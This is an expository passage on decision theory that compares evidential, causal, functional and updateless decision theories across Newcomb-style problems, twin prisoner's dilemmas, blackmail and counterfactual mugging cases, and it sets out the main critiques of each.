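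### When self-knowledge undermines cooperation

The tickle defense may undermine the evidential case for taking only one box in Newcomb's problem. Eells argued that whatever makes a rational agent's choice predictable must work through her beliefs and desires. If she knows them, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, applied similar reasoning to the prisoner's dilemma. By the end of her deliberation, a prisoner knows what she prefers to do, and this gives her nearly as much evidence about the other prisoner as her act will.

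Suppose one twin has almost decided to cooperate and takes this as a sign that the other has too. If she would learn nothing more about the other by going through with it, the other is equally likely to cooperate whatever she does now. EDT then ranks defecting $1,000 higher than cooperating, as CDT does. An agent who uses the tickle defense to justify smoking may therefore lose her reason to cooperate.

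Skyrms found that deliberation need not get this far. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes Skyrms's model of an agent facing Newcomb's problem. She keeps leaning further toward whichever act has the higher evidential value, and the surer she is of her choice, the less evidence it gives her about the box. If she starts out undecided, one-boxing looks far better, so she leans toward it. As she does, the difference between the probability that the box is full if she one-boxes and the probability if she two-boxes shrinks. With the usual payoffs, the two acts are equally good when this difference reaches 0.001, because 0.001 × $1,000,000 is $1,000. She stops there, almost sure that she will take one box.

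Huttegger objects that a rational agent has no reason to stop thinking just because her options are tied. In his own model, she keeps examining her beliefs and desires, the gap shrinks further, and she ends up taking both boxes. This result can fail if she believes hidden factors affect her choice, for instance because the predictor understands her decision-making better than she does. Huttegger regards such an agent as not fully effective. Lewis had already replied to Eells that a decision theory should also guide people who are only partly rational and do not know themselves completely.

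If Huttegger is right, EDT supports cooperation mainly among agents with limited self-knowledge. Exact copies seem to be an exception. Two deterministic copies that receive the same inputs will make the same choice, however well they understand themselves. As long as one copy is not already certain what she will do, the probability that the other cooperates is 1 if she cooperates and 0 if she defects. Knowing her own beliefs and desires cannot remove this evidence, because the other copy also repeats every step from those beliefs and desires to the choice. With a near copy, that knowledge might remove it. If the only remaining uncertainty comes from slips that each makes independently, a slip by one is no evidence of a slip by the other.

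Near-certainty about her own choice can also distort an agent's decision. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent choosing between $1 and $100, with a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike her brain and reverse her choice. If it does, she will need a $1,000 medical check-up. Suppose she is almost sure she will take the $1. Taking the $100 would then be strong evidence that a ray had struck her and that she was about to lose $900 overall. EDT therefore recommends taking the $1, and if she follows it, her odd expectation comes true.

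### XOR blackmail

Self-knowledge does not help with another problem, which Soares and Fallenstein devised in 2015. An agent has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and predicts what she would do if she received a certain letter demanding $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true ("XOR" means "exclusive or"):

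1. She has no termites, and she will pay the $1,000.
2. She has termites, and she will not pay.

The letter explains this rule. There are four possible cases:

| | She would pay | She would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **No termites** | Letter comes; she loses $1,000 | No letter; she loses nothing |
| **Termites** | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter comes; she loses $1,000,000 |

Suppose the letter arrives. If the agent pays, she can be certain that she has no termites, so she expects to lose $1,000. If she refuses, she can be certain that she has them, so she expects to lose $1,000,000. She should therefore pay according to EDT. But paying cannot get rid of termites, so according to CDT she should refuse.

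If 1% of houses have termites, a hundred agents who would pay will receive 99 letters and pay $99,000 in total, while a hundred who would refuse will receive one letter and pay nothing. In each group, one agent will lose $1,000,000 to termites, so being willing to pay costs an average of $990 per agent and protects nobody's house. The tickle defense doesn't help, because an agent who knows her own mind perfectly still pays, even if she already knows that she will.

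A defender of EDT can point out that, of the people who get the letter, those who pay never have termites and those who refuse always do. One-boxers cite the same kind of record, but here the record depends on who receives the letters. Before any letter can arrive, an agent has no reason to think that refusers have termites more often than payers, so if she follows EDT, she would commit to refusing if she could. Once the letter arrives, she would pay, even though she knew the rule all along. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, she would want to cooperate both before and during the game. XOR blackmail is therefore a strong objection to EDT as a general theory, but a weaker one to evidential cooperation.

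### Moving second

The reason to cooperate disappears when the agent learns what the other player has done. Suppose her twin chose first, and she can see that her twin cooperated. Nothing she does now is evidence about her twin's choice, so EDT values cooperating at $1,000,000 and defecting at $1,001,000, and she defects. If she had seen her twin defect, she would have compared $0 for cooperating with $1,000 for defecting, and defected as well. A comment in the online discussion *What's wrong with evidential decision theory* describes the resulting pattern, in which the agent defects if she knows the other player's choice, whichever it was, and cooperates if she does not.

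This is consistent, since the agent has different evidence in each case, but it means that information can leave agents worse off. Oesterheld illustrates this with a game in which each of twenty players can give $2 to every other player or take $5. They get $38 each if they all give and $5 each if they all take. A postal worker who is almost perfect at predicting the players' choices tells one player that 18 of the other 19 will take. She then expects $2 if she gives and $7 if she takes. If he had told her that all 19 would give, she would have expected $38 from giving and $43 from taking, so she would still have taken. When he tells every player his predictions, they have no evidential reason to give, and they can all end up with $5.

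EDT therefore supports less cooperation than many of its sympathizers want. Under EDT, as in Hofstadter's view, an agent should cooperate while the envelopes are sealed. But if someone opens them, EDT recommends defecting. Drescher wants agents to cooperate in some cases even when they know that others have cooperated with them, and EDT cannot justify that.

The problem also affects the player who moves first. If she knows that the second player follows EDT and will see her choice, she can predict that the second player will defect whatever she does. She expects $0 from cooperating and $1,000 from defecting, so she defects. Two followers of EDT who play in turn get $1,000 each, as two followers of CDT would.

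## Functional decision theory: choosing for every copy of the same computation

An agent who follows EDT counts every correlation between her acts and the rest of the world, so she has a reason to cooperate with her twin, but she also pays the sender of the termite letter. If she follows CDT, she keeps her $1,000 but defects against her twin. Functional decision theory (FDT) is an attempt to have her cooperate without also paying the sender. An agent who follows FDT chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anything runs or models that procedure. She cooperates because her twin runs it, and she refuses to pay because whether she has termites does not depend on it.

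FDT grew out of timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky set out in 2010. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* traces its development through a 2015 paper by Soares and Fallenstein, and credits the term "subjunctive dependence" to Drescher's *Good and Real*. Yudkowsky and Soares gave the theory its present name in 2017. Levinstein and Soares defended it in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2020.

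Yudkowsky's 2010 argument compares Newcomb's problem with the smoking lesion. A follower of CDT would bind herself to one-box before the predictor makes its forecast. But she would decline to bind herself not to smoke, even before any cancer spreads, because it would do nothing for her health. So the two problems must differ in a way that matters to decisions, even though EDT treats them alike. Yudkowsky and Soares think the difference is that only the predictor models the agent's reasoning.

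### Two calculators

If two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe each add 6288 and 1048, both will display 7336, even if their designs differ and neither affects the other. Anyone who sees one display can be fairly sure what the other shows. The displays match because both depend on the output of the same computation, a relation Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence.

In functional decision theory, causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator displays, her note depends on the sum too, because she would have written something else if the sum had been different. Coincidences don't count as dependence. If the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if the one in Paris had been green.

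Subjunctive dependence does not require a common cause. Two calculators on Earth share some history, but calculators built by humans and aliens who had discovered arithmetic independently would also agree. Subjunctive dependence could therefore, in principle, link agents who have never had any contact.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not give a strict definition. Barnett suggests that one fact B subjunctively depends on another fact A in any of three situations:

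1. A and B are physical events, and A causes B.
2. A is the fact that an agent's decision function has a certain output for a certain input, and B follows from A logically.
3. A is a fact of that same kind, and B is what the agent physically does.

### Setting the output

A decision function takes an agent's beliefs, goals and observations as its input and returns an act. To work out what would happen if it returned a different act, Yudkowsky and Soares borrow a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl represents a situation as a graph, with arrows running from causes to effects. To find the effects of an act, one sets the act by hand, follows the arrows leading out of it and recalculates whatever they reach. Everything else stays as it was. Pearl writes this operation as "do". FDT uses a graph that also includes the outputs of functions:

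EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Oᵢ | do(F(x) = A)) × U(Oᵢ)

Here F is the agent's decision function, x is its input, and the Oᵢ are the possible outcomes. The agent should choose the act A that maximizes this sum. Levinstein and Soares summarize the difference between this rule and CDT as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." CDT uses the same formula, except that the agent sets her own physical act and leaves F unchanged.

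In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the graph has four nodes. At the top is the output of the function that both twins run. One arrow leads from it to the agent's act and another to her twin's act, and an arrow leads from each act to the agent's payoff. No arrow connects the two acts. The agent then reasons as follows:

1. She sets the output to "cooperate". Following the arrows, she finds that she cooperates and her twin cooperates, so she gets $1,000,000.
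2. She starts again and sets the output to "defect". Now both defect, and she gets $1,000.
3. The first result is better, so her function returns "cooperate".

Her twin goes through the same steps and also cooperates. A follower of CDT could use the same graph, but she would set only her own act. No arrow leads from her act to her twin's, so she would defect.

Even if the twin's act matches the function's output only 99% of the time, cooperating has a much higher expected payoff than defecting.

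By the end, the agent is almost certain that her twin will cooperate, but under FDT she still has no reason to switch to defecting for an extra $1,000. To consider defecting, she has to suppose that the function returns "defect", and on that supposition her twin defects too. Her certainty about what she will do makes no difference, because she never asks what her act is evidence for. The evidential case for cooperating, by contrast, can disappear once an agent knows her own mind well enough.

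The method also applies to larger groups. Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten people who can each pay $1,000 to vote, and who each receive $1,000,000 if all ten do. If they all follow CDT and know that they all do, none will vote unless they expect the other nine to. If they all follow FDT, each sees that the others are reasoning about the problem in the same way, so they all vote and gain $999,000 each.

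### How the verdicts compare

The table leaves aside the tickle defense, which would change some of the entries for EDT.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Newcomb's problem, predictor models the agent | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| Newcomb's problem, predictor checks for a gene | Two boxes | One box | Two boxes |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Abstain | Smoke |
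| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Ordinary blackmail by a good predictor | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| Opponent who always cooperates | Defect | Defect | Defect |

Levinstein and Soares also look for cases in which CDT gives bad advice even by the standards of people who two-box. In one, which they take from Ahmed, Death tells a man in Damascus, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man can stay or flee to Aleppo, and he will live only if he and Death end up in different cities. Death has already chosen a city by predicting the man's choice, and Death's predictions are never wrong. The man values his life at $1,000, and for $1 he can buy a coin whose outcome even Death cannot predict and let it decide where he goes.

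Buying the coin seems sensible, since it turns certain death into a 50% chance of survival. But a follower of CDT does not buy it, because he treats Death's location as fixed. If he thinks there is a probability d that Death will be in Damascus, he values staying at (1 − d) × $1,000 and fleeing at d × $1,000. At least one of these is always $500 or more, while the coin is worth $499. A follower of FDT buys the coin, because Death's prediction changes along with his decision, which makes staying and fleeing both worth nothing.

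Some defenders of CDT have special procedures for unstable cases like this one, in which leaning toward either city makes the other look better. Levinstein and Soares therefore add a third option, climbing Mount Olympus, where dying would let the man talk with the gods. CDT rules out this option by dominance.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Go to Aleppo** | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
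| **Stay in Damascus** | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| **Climb Olympus** | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Climbing is worse than going to Aleppo wherever Death is, so no standard version of CDT permits it. But Death will be wherever the man goes, so he always gets $500 if he climbs and nothing if he doesn't. EDT and FDT both recommend climbing. A committed two-boxer can still reply, as Lewis did to the objection that one-boxers end up richer, that given where Death was, the climber would have done better by going elsewhere.

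### When FDT recommends defecting

FDT does not make an agent kind. Suppose she plays against a simple machine that always cooperates. No arrow leads from her decision function to the machine's choice, so the machine cooperates whether she cooperates or defects. She gets $1,000,000 if she cooperates and $1,001,000 if she defects, so she defects. She also defects against a machine that always defects.

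Most opponents are neither exact copies nor machines of this sort. Suppose the agent thinks the other player runs the same function as she does with probability q, and otherwise chooses independently of her. Cooperating then gains her an expected q × $1,000,000 through the link and costs her the $1,000 she would get by defecting, so she should cooperate if q is above 0.001. This agrees with the evidential threshold, since a q of 0.001 makes the probability of a match 0.5005 if unlinked players are equally likely to cooperate or defect.

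The two theories differ over what can count toward the threshold. Neal imagines groups that vary in how many members cooperate, with each player paired with someone from her own group. Cooperators tend to meet cooperators, because a person who cooperates probably comes from a cooperative group. This correlation can be enough for EDT to recommend cooperating. CDT recommends defecting, and FDT presumably does too, unless group members share a way of making decisions as well as a tendency to cooperate or defect. Neal thinks defecting is correct here and attributes any discomfort about it to moral feeling.

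### Supposing that a function had a different output

Few academic philosophers have adopted FDT. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, says that no academic decision theorist accepts it, not even Levinstein. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replies that a significant share of the most accomplished philosophers now work partly in industry and accept some version of FDT.

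The most serious objection to functional decision theory is that it requires an agent to suppose that a function returns a different output than it does. A function has only one output for a given input. If the twins' function returns "cooperate", it could not have returned "defect" on that input, any more than 6288 and 1048 could have added up to something else. So whenever an agent evaluates an option she will not take, she has to ask what would be true if a logical falsehood were true. Philosophers call the answer a logical counterfactual, or counterlogical, and they have no accepted theory of how to find one.

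In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Barnett points out that an agent could therefore "prove" that the option she is about to reject would bring her any amount of money, and switch to it. Schwarz makes a similar point in *On Functional Decision Theory*. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime number, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions, and conclude that there isn't one. If the suppositions in FDT work like that, then it is true both that the box would be empty if FDT recommended two-boxing and that it would be full.

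Schwarz also doubts that an agent's probabilities would remain consistent. When the agent supposes that her function has a different output, she presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic, which may entail that the function does not have that output. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill tries to picture the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Since the laws of nature rely on mathematics, he ends up with a world that has no atoms and nothing of value.

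Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the missing account is FDT's main drawback compared with CDT, but they consider the problem technical. Mathematicians reason well about conjectures that may turn out to be impossible, and an agent only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how a prediction about her would change if she decided differently. Until the problem is solved, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent has a correct graph.

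The comparison with mathematicians suits an agent who is still deliberating. She does not yet know what her function returns, so she can ask what she would expect if she learned that it returned each answer. But that is a question about evidence, and Bentham's Bulldog argues that this reading turns FDT into a form of EDT. Suppose the predictor only checks whether people have a gene that makes them likely to two-box. Learning that her function returns "one box" would be evidence that she lacks the gene and that the box is full, so she would one-box. Supporters of FDT want her to two-box in this case, because her decision does not affect her genes. They need a kind of supposition that keeps the link between her decision and her twin's but drops the link between her decision and the gene, and so far they have only given examples of it.

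Some defenders reply that CDT has similar problems. One commenter on LessWrong asks what an intervention in Pearl's graphs fundamentally is, and finds the definitions circular. Another asks what makes one possible world "closer" than another in Lewis's theory. CDT does leave these questions open, but it is at least possible for an agent to one-box, whereas FDT requires supposing that a function returns something other than its output, which is impossible.

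Barnett proposes to avoid the impossibility by having the agent suppose that she used a different procedure. In the twin case, she would hold fixed that she and her twin use the same procedure and suppose that it is a cooperative one. If both are defectors, this is false but not contradictory. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar idea and thought it didn't help, because a predictor forecasts the procedure the agent really has, and she must still work out what the predictor would have done if that procedure had behaved differently. Barnett replies that being a certain kind of agent causally influences the prediction, so an ordinary causal graph can include the link.

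### Which systems run the same function?

Even with a theory of counterlogicals, an agent would have to know which other systems run her function. MacAskill argues that there is often no fact about which systems do. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary calculator would not. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means the same abroad as it does here, but the same function in different notation if it means the opposite. Nothing inside the machines determines which interpretation is right. A predictor's simulation of an agent raises the same problem, so whether she should one-box or two-box depends on how the simulation is interpreted.

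On many theories of computation, a physical system performs a computation if its states can be matched with the computation's steps. MacAskill objects that this condition is too easy to satisfy. Part of the American economy might happen to match an agent's decision function, and when the agent considered a different choice, she would have to suppose that the economy was different too.

A commenter on LessWrong suggests, as a practical test, that two systems run the same function if learning one's output helps you work out the other's. The foreign calculator passes, whatever its minus sign means. The commenter applies the test to twin computer programs, one in a red room and one in a blue room, written in languages that differ only in swapping capital and small letters. Swapping "red" and "blue" in a record of one program's reasoning gives a valid record of the other's, and translating between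 the languages doesn't affect this. So if one program cooperates, it can prove that the other does too.

This is a good answer for copies that differ only in notation, but it helps less with near copies, for which no such proof exists. Bentham's Bulldog asks whether changing one person's decision function would also change their brother's, or whether changing Claude Opus 4.6's would also change Claude Opus 4.7's. Levinstein and Soares say that FDT needs a theory of similarity between functions and leave it to future work.

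### Predictors that do not model the agent

Predictors can also succeed without running anything like the agent's decision function. MacAskill describes a predictor who knows that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box, and another who paints the transparent box the agent's favorite color. Levinstein and Soares accept that an agent should take both boxes if she knows that the predictor relied only on her eye color.

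MacAskill thinks this removes much of the motive for FDT, since the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. Neal adds that followers of FDT will leave such games as poor as followers of CDT, so the argument from riches counts against both theories. He considers whether FDT might still recommend one-boxing because the predictor relied on the choices of earlier players, who also had decision functions, but he finds this extravagant. He also argues that FDT is unnecessary if the predictor is accurate enough to simulate a conscious agent, because CDT then recommends one-boxing too. However, FDT and CDT still give different answers for selfish twins.

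It is not always clear which kind of predictor an agent faces. Levinstein and Soares say that Death might look up the man's location in an appointment book, without knowing how he thinks. They still hold that the entry depends on his decision if the book is reliable. Yet a prediction based on eye color does not depend on his decision, even if it is reliable. The difference is presumably that the book would have had a different entry if he had decided otherwise, but a theory of counterlogicals would have to justify that claim.

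MacAskill argues for this point with two series of cases. In the first, a trait causes people both to one-box and to find money in the box, so FDT recommends two-boxing. Then someone checks for the trait and puts the money in by hand. If this makes that person a predictor, FDT switches to recommending one-boxing, although very little has changed. A defender can deny that it switches, since reading a trait is no different from looking at eye color. The second series is harder to answer. The mechanism behind the trait gradually becomes more complicated until it is a full model of the agent's reasoning, so under FDT a tiny physical change at some step must alter what she ought to do.

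Every theory that compares expected utilities has points where its recommendation switches from one option to another. EDT has one in Newcomb's problem, and nobody finds it troubling because the two options are almost equally good there. FDT could switch just as smoothly if dependence came in degrees. A LessWrong commenter suggests this, objecting that questions about sameness call for probabilities other than 0% and 100%. But if MacAskill is right that there is no fact about whether two systems run the same function, it is unclear what these would be probabilities of.

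### Blackmail and procreation

Other critics object to what FDT recommends even when the dependence is clear. In a case from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer can publish a secret that would cost the agent $1,000,000, and demands $1,000. She makes the threat only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The input to the agent's function is now the threat itself, and its output on that input affects whether the threat ever arrives. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse:

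- If the function returns "pay", the threat always comes, and the agent loses $1,000.
- If it returns "refuse", the threat comes 0.09% of the time, and she loses $900 on average.

She therefore refuses, even with the threat in front of her. If the error rate were above 0.1%, she would pay.

Among 10,000 people who would refuse to pay, nine receive a threat and lose a total of $9 million, while 10,000 people who would pay lose $10 million. But each of the nine could have saved $999,000 by paying. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz uses a version in which paying $1 would save the victim from ruin and no similar situation will ever arise again. He thinks it would be insane not to pay. The victim might have avoided the threat by being a different sort of person, but that is no longer an option. Schwarz admits that this is not much of an objection, since neither side can prove its judgment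 from neutral premises. MacAskill raises the same objection with higher stakes in his Bomb case.

In Schwarz's other case, which involves no predictor, someone is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born. FDT therefore recommends having them, and he ends up much worse off than a follower of CDT, who stays childless. The benefit here comes from what someone else did by following the same theory. Schwarz regards this as stranger than the blackmail case, where the benefit comes from the agent's own disposition.

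*Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* quotes a reply from the blogger Heighn, who considers the case unfair to FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT does best in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on nothing about the agent except her behavior. Their example of an unfair problem is a game that punishes anyone who acts like a certain follower of FDT. She is bound to lose, so the right comparison is with a follower of CDT in a game that punishes acting like him. By the same reasoning, a fair comparison would give the childless follower of CDT a father who also followed CDT, and he would then probably not exist. But Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for translating problems in this way, which makes it hard to test the claim that FDT wins every fair problem. Heighn's critic replies that the choice is just whether to have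 children, and that people who follow CDT when making it are happier.

Part of the disagreement is about what a decision theory should evaluate. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares shift between evaluating acts, agents and decision procedures. Someone who has received a blackmail threat may do best to pay, even though the best procedure for someone who might receive one includes refusing. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* quotes Paul Christiano's view that much of the dispute is semantic, because the two sides understand the project of decision theory differently. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the split between good procedures and good acts. Followers of CDT and EDT would pay to commit in advance to refusing blackmail, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to make that commitment, it is rational to behave as though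 one had made it.

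## Updateless decision theory: keeping to the plan you would have made earlier

Updateless decision theory (UDT) turns that argument into a general rule. An agent who follows UDT asks which policy looked best before she received her present information, where a policy is a plan that assigns an act to everything she might observe. She then follows that policy, even if she now knows that another act would lead to a better outcome. UDT and FDT are both forms of logical decision theory (LDT), which treats a decision as a logical fact on which other facts can depend.

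### Choosing a policy

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, describes decisions from the point of view of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm receives a string of data containing all its memories and observations and must return an output. Dai treats the world as a program that calls this algorithm. The algorithm is uncertain which program the world is, so for each possible output, it works out how each of many candidate programs would run if the algorithm returned that output. It then picks the output with the highest expected utility across all the candidates.

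Dai's algorithm never discards a candidate because of what it observes. Usually this makes no difference. A candidate that neither calls the algorithm with the present data nor models its answer runs the same way whatever the algorithm returns, so the algorithm can ignore it and make the same choices as an agent who updates on evidence in the ordinary way. The choices differ when a candidate conflicts with the evidence but still depends on the algorithm's output, for instance because it contains a predictor who forecasts what the algorithm would do with the present data.

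The 2009 version picked an output for one set of observations at a time, which can leave an agent out of step with itself. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, gives an example. Someone flips a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it $10 or $20, but pays nothing unless the agent would have made the same choice after the other result. If the agent expects that it would then have chosen $10, choosing $20 now gets it nothing, so it may settle for $10. Dai's correction in 2010 was to compare whole policies, and "$20 either way" is clearly the best. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the corrected rule as a sum over all the ways the world's history might go:

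EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here f is a policy, E is one possible history, and U(E) is its utility. M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f, judged before the agent observes anything. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest expected utility and, when it observes X, performs f*(X).

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, arrives at a similar rule through a puzzle without predictors or copies. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last, and offers them to Eve one at a time. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, a loss of 10 for her. Accepting each piece makes her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others. Under both CDT and EDT she accepts them all and ends up with −9.

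Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who published the case in 2004, blame Eve's inability to bind herself, not the theories. Meacham replies that an Eve who can bind herself is in a different situation, and that a rule can help the Eve who cannot. Under this rule, she scores complete strategies by her initial probabilities and utilities, then follows one whose score is the best or negligibly lower. She can then stop after, say, a hundred pieces, as she would have bound herself to do if she could.

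In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) separate two ideas in UDT. The first is to choose policies instead of acts, which Gauthier had already advocated in 1994. The second, which FDT shares, is to take into account everything that depends logically on the agent's algorithm. A causal agent that adopted only the first idea would refuse to pay an ordinary blackmailer who predicts its response, but would still pay one whose prediction relied on a copy of its original code.

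### Parfit's hitchhiker and the second mover

In a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a traveler without cash will die in the desert unless a selfish driver takes her to the city. He will take her only if he expects her to withdraw money there and pay him. He cannot make her pay once they arrive, but he can predict whether she will. Suppose his predictions are right 99% of the time, he wants $1,000, and dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

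Once she reaches the city she is safe, and paying would only cost her $1,000. CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money. The driver can usually foresee this, so followers of either theory tend to die in the desert. A follower of UDT compares the two policies from the standpoint of someone still waiting for a ride:

- Pay on arrival: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990.
- Keep the money: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000.

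She therefore pays, even though she is already in the city and the driver has no hold over her.

The same reasoning applies to the prisoner's dilemma when the players move in turn, where two followers of EDT get only $1,000 each. Suppose the first player can foresee the second player's policy and wants as much money as possible for himself. With the usual payoffs, the second player has four policies to choose from:

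| Second player's policy | First player's best move | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect | $1,000 |
| Always cooperate | Defect | $0 |
| Copy the first player's move | Cooperate | $1,000,000 |
| Do the opposite | Defect | $0 |

Copying the first player's move is the best policy, so a second player who follows UDT cooperates after seeing the first player cooperate. She passes up an extra $1,000 that she could take without risk.

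The first player does not need much foresight for this to work. If he cooperates with probability x against someone who copies his move and with probability y against someone who always defects, copying is better for her when x is more than about 1.001 times y. But if her policy makes no difference to what he does, UDT recommends defecting, however generous he has been. When she cooperates, she does so because a policy of cooperating in return gave him a reason to cooperate first, not out of gratitude. In this respect she resembles Gauthier's constrained maximizer, who keeps fair bargains with others like itself.

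### Transparent boxes and a lost coin toss

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see whether the second box holds $1,000,000 before she chooses. Suppose the predictor fills this box if it expects her to take only that box on finding it full. Once she sees the million, taking both boxes is no longer evidence that it is missing, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both. The predictor usually expects this of agents who follow either theory, so they usually find the box empty.

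If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent who always takes both boxes expects $11,000. An agent who leaves the $1,000 when the other box is full, and takes both when it is empty, expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. An agent who follows UDT therefore leaves the $1,000 even when she can see that the other box is full. Meacham points out that EDT fails by its own standard here. Before the agent sees the boxes, learning that she will follow EDT would be worse news than learning that she will follow a rule that leaves the $1,000.

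Vladimir Nesov introduced a harder case, counterfactual mugging, in March 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. An honest and reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $1,000. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $1,000,000, but only if it predicts she would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor asks for the money.

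Paying now brings her nothing, so CDT and EDT recommend refusing. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth:

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

A policy of refusing was worth $0, so a follower of UDT pays. As *Another attempt to explain UDT* explains, learning how the coin landed doesn't change her choice, because her decision still applies to both results and she gives them equal weight.

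Followers of the other theories would have agreed to pay if asked early enough. According to the encyclopedia entry, a follower of EDT would normally commit to paying at any time before she learns the result. A follower of CDT would commit only if the predictor had not yet scanned her.

Paying the mugger is harder to accept than paying the driver. The traveler is alive because she is someone who pays, so she has received something for her money. The agent who lost the toss never gets anything for hers, because her policy would have benefited her only if the coin had landed heads.

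### Guaranteed Payoffs and the bomb

MacAskill thinks that verdicts like these break a basic rule, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, under which an agent who is certain what each option would bring her should take the one that brings her the most. A defender might object that nobody is ever completely certain, but MacAskill replies that a similar principle would cover agents who are nearly certain.

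His Bomb case illustrates the violation. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put a bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying that the agent would take the right box. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

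CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. FDT and UDT recommend taking the left box, because that policy is better when judged in advance. An agent whose policy is to take the right box almost always pays $100, while one who would take the left box even with a bomb in it finds a bomb there only once in a trillion trillion cases. If burning to death is as bad for her as losing $10 million, her expected loss from the bomb is far less than a trillionth of a cent. Taking the left box is the better policy unless she would give up more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars to avoid the fire.

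The arithmetic is sound, but this agent can see the bomb. If she follows the policy, she dies in agony to save $100, and nobody benefits. MacAskill finds this recommendation much harder to believe than even the worst ones from CDT or EDT.

Anyone who one-boxes in the original Newcomb's problem should be careful about appealing to Guaranteed Payoffs. The friend who can see into the opaque box is certain of the payoffs, so the principle supports her advice to take both boxes. A one-boxer who accepts the principle has to hold, as followers of EDT do, that one should switch to taking both boxes after looking inside, whatever is there.

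### A dispute partly about the word "rational"

Both sides agree that the traveler is better off if she is someone who will pay, and that she should bind herself to paying if she can. They disagree about whether paying once she is in the city is rational, or is an irrational act that follows from a disposition it was rational to acquire. *On Functional Decision Theory* describes the second view as standard among philosophers.

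Some writers think little depends on the answer. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* keeps the recommendations but describes them as "cooperating with your past self", a consideration separate from decision theory. MacAskill uses chess to illustrate his distinction between acts and decision procedures. Checkmate settles who has won, but players are more likely to win if they follow rules such as not bringing the queen out too early.

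Changing the label does not settle what anyone should do, though. Suppose a government has threatened nuclear retaliation to deter an attack, and the attack comes anyway. Its leaders may agree that making the threat was wise and that carrying it out would save nobody, but they still have to decide whether to launch.

The choice of decision theory also matters for an agent that can rewrite itself. An agent that already follows the policy it would have chosen earlier has less reason to rewrite itself than a causal agent does. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches mathematical results on when agents that use versions of UDT would keep their properties over time.

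### Which earlier standpoint?

A natural objection is that an agent should act on her current beliefs, not her earlier ones. Meacham answers that this begs the question if "should" means only that standard decision theory recommends it. Her policy also takes account of what she has learned, since it can assign different acts to different evidence. It is much less clear which earlier beliefs she should use to choose the policy.

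Meacham considers three sets of beliefs the agent could use to judge plans. She could use the first beliefs she ever had, but this seems arbitrary, and few adults would want to follow the plans that looked best to them as small children. She could use the probabilities she ought to have with no evidence, which Meacham finds more attractive, though philosophers disagree about whether there is a single correct set. Or she could use the initial beliefs of an ideal person in her situation.

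Often there is no moment in an agent's actual past when she could have made the plan. In counterfactual mugging, she may first hear of the offer when the predictor tells her she has lost the coin toss, so she never knew the rules without also knowing the result. To justify paying, she has to imagine a point of view that nobody has occupied, from which she knows the predictor's rule but not how the coin landed.

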